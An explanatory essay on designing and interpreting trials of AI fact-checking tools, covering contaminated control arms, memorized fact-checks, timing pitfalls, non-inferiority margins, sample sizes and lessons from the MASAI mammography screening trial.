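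Suppose a tool cuts the time per claim from ten minutes to seven. If people in the control arm use an equally good chatbot for 40% of their claims, their average falls to 8.8 minutes, and the tool appears to save about 20% instead of 30%. Similarly, if AI help lowers accuracy by five points, the study will find a loss of about three, because people in the control arm are making some of the same mistakes. This second error is more dangerous because it favours the tool. With a non-inferiority margin of four points, a tool that should fail could pass.

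It is hard to tell how far this has affected the existing experiments. Online participants work unsupervised and can open a chatbot in another tab, even if the researchers ask them not to. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, so few of them can have looked up the answers. But the researchers generated their explanations in the summer of 2023, when fewer people used chatbots. Jain and colleagues let the unaided group research sentences online, so a low score in their experiment would be weaker evidence that people had avoided AI.

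Search without AI is not a neutral baseline either. Churina and colleagues cite research in which asking people to search online about a false claim could increase their belief in it. One reason may be that the results for a new falsehood are mostly pages repeating it. The paper also cites evidence that repetition alone makes a claim seem truer. When search misleads people, an AI tool can outperform the search-only control group just by misleading them less.

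Search doesn't always mislead, however. In Churina and colleagues' first session, people who searched for themselves were more accurate than those who read unrelated news, although the researchers did not randomise those two groups together. The effect probably depends on what the search engine finds. If the results include fact-checking websites, participants may simply find the answer. But removing those websites, as Fan and colleagues did, takes away some of the pages most likely to correct a false claim, so the control arm may do worse than in ordinary life.

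### Published answers in the search results and in the model

When researchers reuse claims that professionals have already checked, a participant may find the published verdict through a search engine, a tool may retrieve it, or it may be in a model's training data. Only the 174 claims in Arya and colleagues' study were new enough that a published verdict was unlikely, and nobody in that study used the tool.

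A published verdict can bias the results in either direction, depending on which arm finds it. If only the tool retrieves the verdict, the tool looks faster and more accurate than it would be on a new claim. If only people in the control arm find it, they finish quickly and the tool seems to add little. If both arms find it, the experiment measures how long people take to copy an answer.

Removing fact-checking websites from a search engine does not change what a model has memorized. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset drawn from fact-checking websites, and 55 from ClimateCheck, a dataset of social media posts about the climate. They kept the prompt the same and varied the evidence.

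| Evidence given to the model | Accuracy on AVeriTeC | Accuracy on ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from a simple keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Evidence chosen by the dataset's human annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Without any evidence, the model judged 51 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims correctly, only four fewer than with ideal evidence. It may have memorized the published fact-checks, or AVeriTeC itself, during training. But it could also have learned the relevant facts from other sources, which would let it judge a claim correctly without having seen a fact-check of it.

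The wording of the claims and the mix of labels offer another explanation. Nearly 60% of the claims in AVeriTeC's training set are labelled "refuted", so a program that always chose that label would do fairly well on a similar sample. Usmanova and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier using only the words of each claim, and it was right 55% of the time. The ClimateCheck results suggest that memory isn't the whole explanation. Its labels come from comparing posts with scientific abstracts, so the model had no published verdict of the usual kind to remember, yet its score without evidence was only one claim short of its best. The 81.0% is also imprecise because it is based on 63 claims, and its 95% interval runs from about 70% to 89%.

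The fall to 38.1% shows how much weak retrieval can reduce accuracy. On the full dataset, the keyword search found only about 13% of the relevant evidence, so most of the passages the model received can't have helped. The model may have abandoned correct answers because the passages didn't support them, as a careful checker would if there were no other evidence. When the researchers let the model trigger a second search, its accuracy rose to 47.6%. But a similar keyword search raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, from 64.0% to 70.8%, perhaps because that model had less stored knowledge.

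In experiments with people, a tool's accuracy on old claims may not carry over to new ones, because a model that can answer most of the old claims from its training data can make a poor search system look good. When a claim is an hour old, the model has to depend on the search, and participants would then see many more wrong answers than the experiment suggested. The explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment probably relied little on memorized facts, since GPT-3.5 was right only 59.5% of the time without its passages, on a set of claims that was half true and half false.

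Using earlier fact-checks is a legitimate part of newsroom work. Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a large British news organisation in late 2021. One fact-checker described the team's own previous articles as a very common source on an unfamiliar subject, partly because they link to the documents a checker needs. In another example, a television programme claimed that 90% of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated, and the checker already knew from recent work that the figure was about 36%. An experiment that removes all earlier fact-checks therefore makes the job harder than it often is, and one that includes the exact verdict makes it far too easy.

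### What the clock counts

Time per claim includes anything a participant does before submitting a verdict, such as answering the door or starting another paid task. Roitero and colleagues required at least three seconds on each claim and mention no upper limit. Nineteen ten-minute breaks among the 600 judgments in the full-page arm would be enough to produce the entire difference between the arms. The 13% saving is calculated from the total times, which every break inflates. Their significance test compares the order of the times, so a few very long ones hardly affect it.

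Longer times don't necessarily mean more careful work. Roitero and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time people took and how much they said they had relied on the evidence. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.1 overall. Among people who read explanations it was −0.54, so those who took longer tended to do worse, perhaps because they found the claims confusing. That group had only 16 people, so the pattern may be due to chance.

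Practice also affects the times. Participants in both arms of the summary experiment got faster from claim to claim, so their average times partly reflect how long people take to learn a new screen. A short session may therefore understate a tool's benefit if its interface takes longer to learn than ordinary search, or overstate it if people who search for themselves have more room to improve with practice.

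Even the number of ratings per hour depends on which ratings the researchers count. In the first wave of their experiment, Jain and colleagues collected 25.2 ratings per hour of work. To limit the influence of fast raters, they used only the first 28 ratings from each person. Counting only those ratings would give a pace of about 13 an hour, roughly half the real one, so they can't be used to compare the speed of different waves.

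Most experiments measure only the time taken to reach a verdict, not the time spent finding and correcting mistakes afterwards. A fact-checker interviewed by Procter and colleagues said that reviewers at Full Fact do almost as much work as writers, because they rebuild the evidence from the beginning. Suppose a tool saves the writer ten minutes per claim, but five more drafts in every hundred come back for correction, and each correction takes two hours. Those corrections add an average of six minutes per claim, so the newsroom saves four minutes instead of ten, and it would lose more if an error were published.

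### Time people feel they have saved

When researchers ask people how much time a tool saves instead of timing them, the answers can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with software developers run at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

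The measured times also came from the developers, who logged the minutes they spent on each task. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the logged times. But they misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI. Nobody observes that time directly, so the comparison had to come from random assignment.

Becker and colleagues also recorded developers' screens, which let them look for time that a log might miss. When AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the model, waiting for it and reading its output. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. The measured times included changes made after a colleague's review, unlike those in the fact-checking experiments.

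The slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. In a second trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025, returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, and METR thought the true gain was probably larger because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some developers also had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. A fact-checker who phones a source while an agent searches the web would have the same difficulty.

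The wording of a question can also change the answer. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When the survey asked in several ways how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured time, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected.

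Fact-checking differs from programming, and fact-checkers might overestimate or underestimate the time their tools save. But several favourable reports about these tools also rely on users' untimed impressions, including Mike Caulfield's remark that his overnight agent saves hours. It may well save hours, but we can't tell how many from the impression of someone who hasn't timed the work without it.

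### Crowdworkers and newsrooms

The experiments with crowdworkers test something closer to a first draft than to a published fact-check. A crowdworker doesn't have to defend a verdict, and usually loses nothing and hears no more about it if it is wrong. Newsrooms have more to lose, and one editor told Procter and colleagues that an error made while accusing others of spreading disinformation is "an open goal". Full Fact requires at least three people to work on every article, and a complicated one may involve eight or ten.

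Responsibility could change the results in either direction. Professionals who fear a public mistake may recheck everything, and so catch more of a tool's errors but save less time. But they also work under pressure that study participants don't feel. One journalist interviewed by Procter and colleagues admitted that people in a hurry return to familiar websites and get slightly lazy. A convincing explanation from an AI tool could become another shortcut. Jain and colleagues still found over-reliance when they offered a bonus for accuracy, but losing a payment is very different from having to publish a correction under one's own name.

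The scoring rules also discourage the caution that a newsroom needs. Jain and colleagues let participants answer that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but asked them to avoid doing so and counted the answer as wrong. Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment had to choose between true and false. A fact-checker who isn't sure can call an expert or leave the claim unpublished. Warren and colleagues let people choose more research instead of accepting the AI's prediction, which is closer to real practice, although in a newsroom that research might take an afternoon.

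Accuracy scores count every mistake equally, but newsrooms treat some mistakes as more serious than others. Editors in Procter and colleagues' study chose claims partly by how far they had spread and how much harm they could do. A wrong verdict on whether drinking bleach cures a disease matters more than one on a minor statistic, so two tools with the same accuracy could differ greatly in the harm their errors cause. None of the eight studies weighted its claims by reach or potential harm.

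Before checking a claim, professionals also have to agree on what it means. Staff at Full Fact discussed a magazine article which said that vaccines can't stop the coronavirus spreading. This was true if it meant that vaccination doesn't prevent every infection, but false if it meant that vaccination makes no difference to the spread, and the rest of the article pointed to the second reading. A crowdworker who sees only a single sentence can't consult the article or discuss the meaning with a colleague.

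Experts also disagree when checking claims. In *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI-written news, their agreement score was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. They could reasonably differ, for example, over whether the evidence justified the words "most states". A professional fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous in some identifiable way. For example, one report said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. A single expert's verdict can therefore be an unreliable reference label, and a second check, even by an AI, may catch details the expert missed.

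Professionals also differ in how they work. Full Fact generally starts from documents and consults experts when the subject is unfamiliar. The news organisation in Procter and colleagues' study nearly always speaks to experts, because quoting them helps to protect its reputation for impartiality. A tool that finds documents faster would replace a larger part of the work at Full Fact, so even a sound experiment at one organisation might give the wrong estimate of the time saved at the other.

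Teamwork makes it even harder to predict how many of a tool's errors would reach the public. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read wrong explanations accepted about 65% of them. If three members of a newsroom were no better at spotting errors but checked independently, and any one of them could stop publication, about 27% of the errors would get past all three. If they all relied on the same explanation, as many as 65% could get through. The benefit of extra readers depends on whether they look at the evidence for themselves, and experiments on people working alone can't measure that.

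## How to design a study that can show time saved without accuracy lost

A trial in working newsrooms can include the editing, discussion and correction that experiments on people working alone leave out. Suppose several fact-checking organisations are deciding whether to adopt a tool that finds evidence and drafts a verdict. Their fact-checkers work on real claims, some with the new tool and some with whatever they use now. The main outcomes are time and accuracy.

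### The two main outcomes

Time to a publishable verdict is the total time that staff, including editors, spend on a claim from when a fact-checker opens it to when an editor approves the verdict and its evidence. Researchers should also record the elapsed time, because a claim can spread while it waits for a verdict.

Accuracy is the share of approved verdicts that match reference labels set by a separate panel. Researchers should also score first drafts. If drafts written with the tool are less accurate than those written without it, but approved verdicts are equally accurate, editors are catching the tool's errors, and the time outcome will include the time they spend doing so.

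Every claim assigned to an arm has to stay in the analysis. If people with the tool gave up on more of the hard claims, counting only finished claims would make the tool look faster and more accurate than it is. A study could treat a claim with no verdict after five working days as "not enough evidence" and count all the time spent on it.

The time test looks for a reduction. The tool passes if the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of assisted to control time lies wholly below 1. The accuracy test looks for non-inferiority, with δ as the margin:

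lower limit of the 95% interval for (assisted accuracy − control accuracy) > −δ

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies the same rule to drugs. If a tool's true accuracy loss were exactly the margin, δ, it would have a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. The invented results below use a margin of three percentage points.

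| Difference in accuracy | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 points | −2.3 to 1.3 | Pass |
| −0.5 points | −4.0 to 3.0 | Fail: too imprecise |
| −1.5 points | −2.7 to −0.3 | Pass, although accuracy fell |

In the last row, the tool almost certainly reduced people's accuracy, but by less than the organisations had agreed to accept. Anyone reporting that result should state the loss rather than write that accuracy was unchanged.

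Careless work makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass, because noisy data make the arms look more alike. For example, if a panel mislabels one in ten true-or-false claims at random, a real accuracy loss of five percentage points shows up as four. In a trial that looks for an improvement, the same noise usually hides the tool's benefit.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) considers adding a placebo group, where ethics allow, the best way to show that a trial can detect a real difference, which it calls assay sensitivity. A fact-checking trial could do something similar by using old claims, whose verdicts won't be published, and giving a third group five minutes per claim and no search engine. If the trial can't detect that this group is less accurate, then finding no loss of accuracy with the tool is little evidence that there was none.

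### Choosing the margin

The margin is easier to discuss as a number of mistakes. For an organisation that checks 1,000 claims a year, three percentage points means up to 30 more wrong verdicts. That would raise the total from 200 to 230 if accuracy starts at 80% (a 15% increase), but from 50 to 80 if it starts at 95% (a 60% increase). A newsroom's approved verdicts should be right far more often than those of paid volunteers in an online experiment, so a margin that suits the experiment may be much too generous for the newsroom.

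Editors can estimate what a wrong verdict costs in staff time, including the correction and the complaints, and work out the loss of accuracy that would cancel the tool's benefit:

break-even loss = time saved per claim ÷ cost of one extra error

If the tool saves half an hour per claim and each error takes ten hours to deal with, a drop in accuracy of five percentage points cancels out the time saved. If each error takes 25 hours, a drop of two points is enough. The study's margin, meaning the largest drop in accuracy it will accept, should be well below this break-even point, because at break-even the newsroom saves no time, and the calculation leaves out the harm to readers.

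It also relies on a time saving that nobody has measured yet, and the medical literature is divided on whether expected benefits should influence the margin. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) describes the margin as a loss that is acceptable given the new treatment's other advantages, such as lower cost. EMA would let regulators weigh a modest loss against an advantage that a trial has demonstrated, but would not let planners widen the margin in advance by assuming that advantage.

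The stricter approach suits newsrooms better. A tool expected by its developers to save 30 minutes might save only five and still pass the time test, while being allowed a loss of accuracy that only a 30-minute saving would justify. Editors could instead set the margin at a loss too small to matter even to the people a false claim might hurt. They could start from the ordinary variation between competent colleagues, then use the break-even figure to check that the margin isn't too high.

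Planners shouldn't choose a margin to suit the size of trial they can run. The EMA says that if no feasible trial could rule out a loss that matters, they should admit this rather than pick a wider margin that a feasible trial could meet.

A single margin also treats all errors alike. The organisations could give more weight to errors on dangerous health claims, but FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, describes the risk of combining outcomes of unequal importance. The weighted total can improve even if dangerous errors increase. There will probably be too few dangerous errors for a separate test, so the panel should review each one and the researchers should publish the counts for each arm.

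### Why both tests must pass

When a trial counts as a success if any one of several outcomes passes its test, each test adds another chance of a false positive, so researchers have to apply a stricter standard to each. Here the tool succeeds only if it passes both the time test and the accuracy test, so no correction is necessary.

Requiring success on both outcomes raises the chance of missing a tool that works. FDA gives the example of two independent outcomes, each with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. The chance of succeeding on both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The agency does not accept looser tests to make up for this, so the remedy is a larger trial.

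The accuracy test will usually determine how many people a fact-checking trial needs. Suppose the tool cuts average time by 20%, the standard deviation of times equals their mean, and times from the same person have a correlation of 0.3. About 142 people per arm, each checking 20 claims, would give the time test 90% power, but the accuracy test would need more than twice as many people.

### How many people and how many claims

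For two arms with true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of judgments needed in each is:

judgments per arm = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ δ²

The values 1.96 and 1.28 correspond to a one-sided 2.5% error rate and 90% power. If accuracy is 80% in both arms and the margin is three points, each arm needs 10.5 × 0.32 ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,740 judgments.

That figure treats every judgment as independent, but verdicts from the same person tend to be alike. The multiplier that allows for this is:

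1 + (claims per person − 1) × within-person correlation

If each participant judges 20 claims and the correlation between judgments by the same person is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. Each arm then needs about 7,290 judgments, or 365 people. Widening the margin for accuracy loss to five percentage points reduces that to 132 people per arm.

The calculation also assumes that the tool has no effect on accuracy. If the tool lowers accuracy by one percentage point, showing that the loss is below three points takes about 835 people per arm. If it raises accuracy by two points, about 127 per arm are enough. Higher baseline accuracy doesn't necessarily make the trial smaller. At a baseline of 95%, a margin that allows 15% more errors is only 0.75 points wide, and the trial needs about 17,700 judgments per arm before any multiplier.

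Few countries have 730 professional fact-checkers. Having each person work both with and without the tool helps a lot, and running the trial for months in several newsrooms helps more. All the designs below have 90% power with a three-point margin. In the last two, the tool is assumed to affect some people's accuracy more than others'.

| Design | People in total | Verdicts in total |
|---|---|---|
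| One arm each, 20 claims | 730 | 14,600 |
| Both arms, 20 claims, tool affects everyone equally | 355 | 7,100 |
| Both arms, 200 claims, tool affects everyone equally | 36 | 7,200 |
| Both arms, 200 claims, effects vary by 5 points | 65 | 13,000 |
| Both arms, 200 claims, effects vary by 10 points | 153 | 30,600 |

("Vary by 5 points" means that the true effect of the tool on each person's accuracy has a standard deviation of five points.)

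Thirty-six people could come from half a dozen organisations, and at one claim per working day they would finish in about ten months. But if the tool helps some fact-checkers and harms others, more claims from the same people can't show how it would affect the rest of the profession. An organisation that only wants to know about its own current staff can ignore this variation between people and use the smaller number.

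The panel would still have to label 7,200 claims. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid for a much easier task, that would cost $54,000.

### How a Swedish trial tested workload and safety

The closest model for such a trial comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could reduce the number of readings without missing more cancers.

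*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, compared radiologists working with and without AI. In the assisted arm, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for roughly the riskiest 30% of examinations, marks on suspicious areas. They saw the marks only after looking at the images without them. In the control arm, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

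The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. These roughly correspond to errors that get past a newsroom and come to light later. The researchers chose a relative margin of 20% by weighing the reading workload against the number of interval cancers, the kind of trade-off the EMA would now discourage at the planning stage.

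*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the result for 105,934 randomly assigned women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior at a margin of 20%, but it would have failed at a margin of 15%.

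In the trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers present, compared with 73.8% without AI. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both arms. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes an increase of 18%.

In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, a reduction of 44.3%. Much of this reduction followed from the design, because 92% of the women in the AI arm had scores that called for only one reader. Lång and colleagues counted readings but did not measure time. They estimated a saving of 4.6 months of one radiologist's work by assuming 50 readings an hour in both arms. The conclusion that AI saved time doesn't depend much on that assumption, since each reading with AI would have had to take about 80% longer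 to cancel the saving. A fact-checking tool that saves 20% of the time has much less room for error, so its researchers have to measure time directly.

Unlike the newsroom trial, MASAI made workload a secondary outcome and did not have to pass a test on it. It is otherwise a good guide. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening had found only three cancers per 1,000, but it found 6.1. A newsroom trial needs a similar rule, such as pausing if the tool contributes to more than a set number of serious published errors.

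The trial also shows why a large study can still produce wide confidence intervals. More than 100,000 women took part, but the comparison of interval cancers is based on about 175 cases. A fact-checking trial with a very accurate tool has the same problem, because the precision of its estimates of the tool's mistakes depends on how many mistakes there are.

### Random assignment by person or by claim

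Assigning each fact-checker to one arm for the whole trial is the cleanest method, because nobody in the control arm learns from the tool, but it needs the most people. Randomly assigning claims to arms is more efficient. Each time a fact-checker opens a claim, the software randomly makes the tool available or unavailable for that claim.

The software should assign a claim to be checked with or without the tool only after an editor has accepted the claim and chosen who will check it. Otherwise an editor who likes the tool might send it the claims that suit it. In the MASAI trial, the computer assigned each examination to an arm after the radiographer had taken the images. The radiologists read examinations from both arms, and rolled a die before each session to decide which arm to work on. Working in sessions means people don't have to change methods every few minutes, and a newsroom could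 assign whole days to one arm in the same way.

The weakness of assigning claims is carry-over, where working in one condition changes how people work in the other. If people learn good habits from the tool, they also do better without it, and the trial underestimates its benefit. Harmful carry-over is more worrying because it can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose using the tool lowers people's accuracy by four points, and the careless habits it encourages lower their unaided accuracy by two. The trial would measure a loss of only two points, and the tool could pass if the margin for lost accuracy were three points.

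Giving some fact-checkers the tool only after the trial ends would help show whether it affects unaided work. If their accuracy stays level while everyone else's unaided accuracy falls, the tool is probably the cause. With few people in this group, the comparison would detect only large effects. Testing fact-checkers again later without the tool would add evidence.

Fact-checkers in the control arm may also use chatbots. Chatbot use belongs in the control condition if it is normal practice in their newsroom, but it is a problem if the trial is meant to compare the tool with work done without AI, because it makes the arms more alike. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of reporting in major medical journals, notes an older warning that analysing everyone in the arm they were assigned to can favour a finding of non-inferiority.

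Dropping the claims where someone in the control arm broke the rules and used a chatbot could make that arm look better than it is, because people may turn to a chatbot when a claim is hard. EMA advises against routinely excluding such cases, but also against ignoring a switch from one treatment to the other. Researchers should keep every claim, record chatbot use, and decide in advance how to estimate what the control arm would have done without it.

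### Analysing accuracy and time

Accuracy varies with the person and with the difficulty of the claim. If everyone checks the same claims, an analysis that allows only for differences between people will overstate the certainty of its results. The usual solution is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the tool while allowing each person and each claim to have its own baseline. The model should also let the tool's effect vary between people and between claims.

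Variation between claims matters a great deal for AI tools because they help when they are right and harm when they are wrong. The invented tool from the start raised accuracy by 15 points on 80% of claims and lowered it by 30 points on the other 20%, so its effect has a standard deviation of 18 points across claims. In a trial with 200 such claims, the choice of claims alone would produce a standard error of about 1.3 points. For 90% power with a margin of three points, the total standard error has to be about 0.9 points. Adding participants would not reduce the error from the choice of claims, so the trial would need at least 380 different claims. The newsroom trial avoids this limit if each of its 7,200 verdicts concerns a different claim.

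Models for right-or-wrong outcomes usually produce odds ratios. Researchers have to convert these into a difference in percentage points, because that is how they defined the margin.

Times need different treatment because they are skewed: most claims take an hour or two, while a few take days. Researchers often analyse the logarithm of time, which reduces the influence of very long checks. But a newsroom still has to pay for the staff time those checks take. Suppose nine claims take 40 minutes each in the control arm and a tenth takes two hours. With the tool, the nine take 30 minutes each, but the tenth takes four hours because the tool led the checker to search for a document that didn't exist. An analysis of logarithms shows a saving of 17% and the median falls by 25%, even though the total time rises from 480 minutes to 510.

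The main time outcome should be the ratio of average time with the tool to average time without it, since this shows whether the staff spent fewer hours. Researchers can calculate its confidence interval by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing random samples of the fact-checkers, with replacement, and recalculating the ratio. The median time is also worth reporting because it shows how long a typical claim takes.

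Missing data can also bias the result. Some standard methods fill the gaps in both arms from the same distribution, which makes the arms look more alike. The EMA advises against using these methods for the main analysis. Researchers should also report how much less accurate the missing assisted verdicts would have to be than the observed ones for the tool to fail the accuracy test.

### Scores that merge speed and accuracy

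Researchers sometimes combine the two outcomes into one number, such as correct verdicts per hour, which can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose people without a tool take 60 minutes per claim and are right 80% of the time, while people with it take 40 minutes and are right 70% of the time. Correct verdicts per hour rise 31%, from 0.80 to 1.05, but wrong verdicts per hour more than double, from 0.20 to 0.45. Another common score, average time divided by accuracy, also appears to improve, falling from 75 minutes per correct verdict to 57.

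Both scores treat a wrong verdict as nothing worse than wasted time. A more honest combination puts a price on each error:

total cost per claim = minutes spent + share of verdicts wrong × cost of an error in minutes

If an error counts as two hours of lost time, the tool reduces the total from 84 minutes to 76. If it counts as four hours, the tool raises the total from 108 minutes to 112. The totals are equal when an error counts as 200 minutes. This is a useful additional analysis because editors can put in their own figure, but it can't replace the two tests, since almost any fast tool would succeed if the figure were low enough.

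### Studying errors that rarely happen

As tools improve, a trial on ordinary claims will contain fewer tool errors. Researchers can increase the number by choosing more claims the tool is likely to get wrong or by adding errors themselves.

Choosing harder claims makes the tool produce real errors, as plausible as those it makes in normal use. To find such claims, researchers could run the tool on several hundred old claims and see which kinds it gets wrong. They could also ask people to rate difficulty. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a five-point scale for how hard an article looks to verify. It runs from articles a reader could debunk within a minute to those with several claims that need experts and may be impossible to settle. Their raters scored false or misleading AI-written articles without doing any research, so the ratings reflect only how hard the articles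 looked. A tool may fail on a claim that looks simple, so the trial on old claims is the better guide.

Adding known errors gives researchers more control. They can show some people the tool's correct output for a claim and others a version with a wrong verdict and an argument supporting it, so that the claim is equally difficult for both groups. Invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so real mistakes from an older version of the tool are a reasonable compromise. In a working newsroom, someone might also publish a planted error, so researchers should use old claims or have the software reveal the error before an editor can approve it.

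Either method gives the trial more tool errors than everyday use would, so its overall accuracy figures won't apply there. Researchers can correct this by weighting the results to the tool's natural error rate, using the mixture formula that gave the break-even points for explanations. Suppose people with the tool are right 94% of the time when it is right and 45% when it is wrong, while the control group scores 90% and 75% on the same claims. If the tool is wrong on a quarter of the trial's claims, it appears to lower accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. At its natural error rate of 4%, it raises accuracy by 2.6 points.

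The table shows what researchers gain and lose by including extra errors. It assumes 1,000 independent verdicts per arm.

| | 4% tool errors | 25% tool errors |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts per arm where the tool is wrong | 40 | 250 |
| Margin of error where the tool is wrong | ±20 points | ±8 points |
| Margin of error overall, at the natural rate | ±2.5 points | ±2.6 points |

Researchers learn far more about how people handle errors, and lose almost no precision overall, if the trial includes a larger share of hard claims than the newsroom normally handles. They then weight each difficulty group by its share of the newsroom's normal work divided by its share of the trial. If hard claims make up 10% of the normal work and half of the trial, each hard claim counts 0.2 times and each ordinary claim 1.8 times.

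Weighting corrects the mix of claims but not the extra suspicion that frequent errors may cause. Researchers could test for this by giving some participants a tool that is wrong on 5% of claims and others one that is wrong on 15%, then checking whether the 15% group catches a larger share of the errors. If it does, the results from the 5% group are closer to normal use.

The natural error rate will also change whenever the developer updates the tool. Researchers should keep one version throughout the trial if they can, and save the claims and web pages to test later versions on the same material. Lång and colleagues planned to store the mammograms from MASAI for this purpose. Researchers can measure a new version's error rate this way, but they need another trial to learn how people respond to it.

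### What to register and report

A margin protects against wishful thinking only if outsiders can see that the researchers chose it before they had results. In medicine they often can't. Reinaud and colleagues examined 327 non-inferiority trials that researchers had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, in 2022 and 2023. Only 9.2% had stated the margin when they registered. A fact-checking trial should register the following before it begins:

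- the tool's version, and which other AI tools each arm may use
- who can take part, which claims qualify, and how software assigns them
- the exact start and end of the time measurement, with rules for breaks and unfinished claims
- the margin, the reasons for it, and the requirement that both tests pass
- the assumptions behind the sample size
- how the panel sets reference labels, and the date of the evidence it may use
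- the statistical models, the treatment of missing data and rule-breaking, and any weights for tool errors
- the conditions for stopping early

The published report should then give:

- the difference in accuracy and the ratio of average times, each with its 95% interval
- accuracy in both arms where the tool was right and where it was wrong
- median times, and the time editors spent on review and correction
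- the number of people and claims assigned to each arm, and what happened to those missing from the results
- every serious error that reached publication, by arm
- all departures from the registered plan, with the data and code
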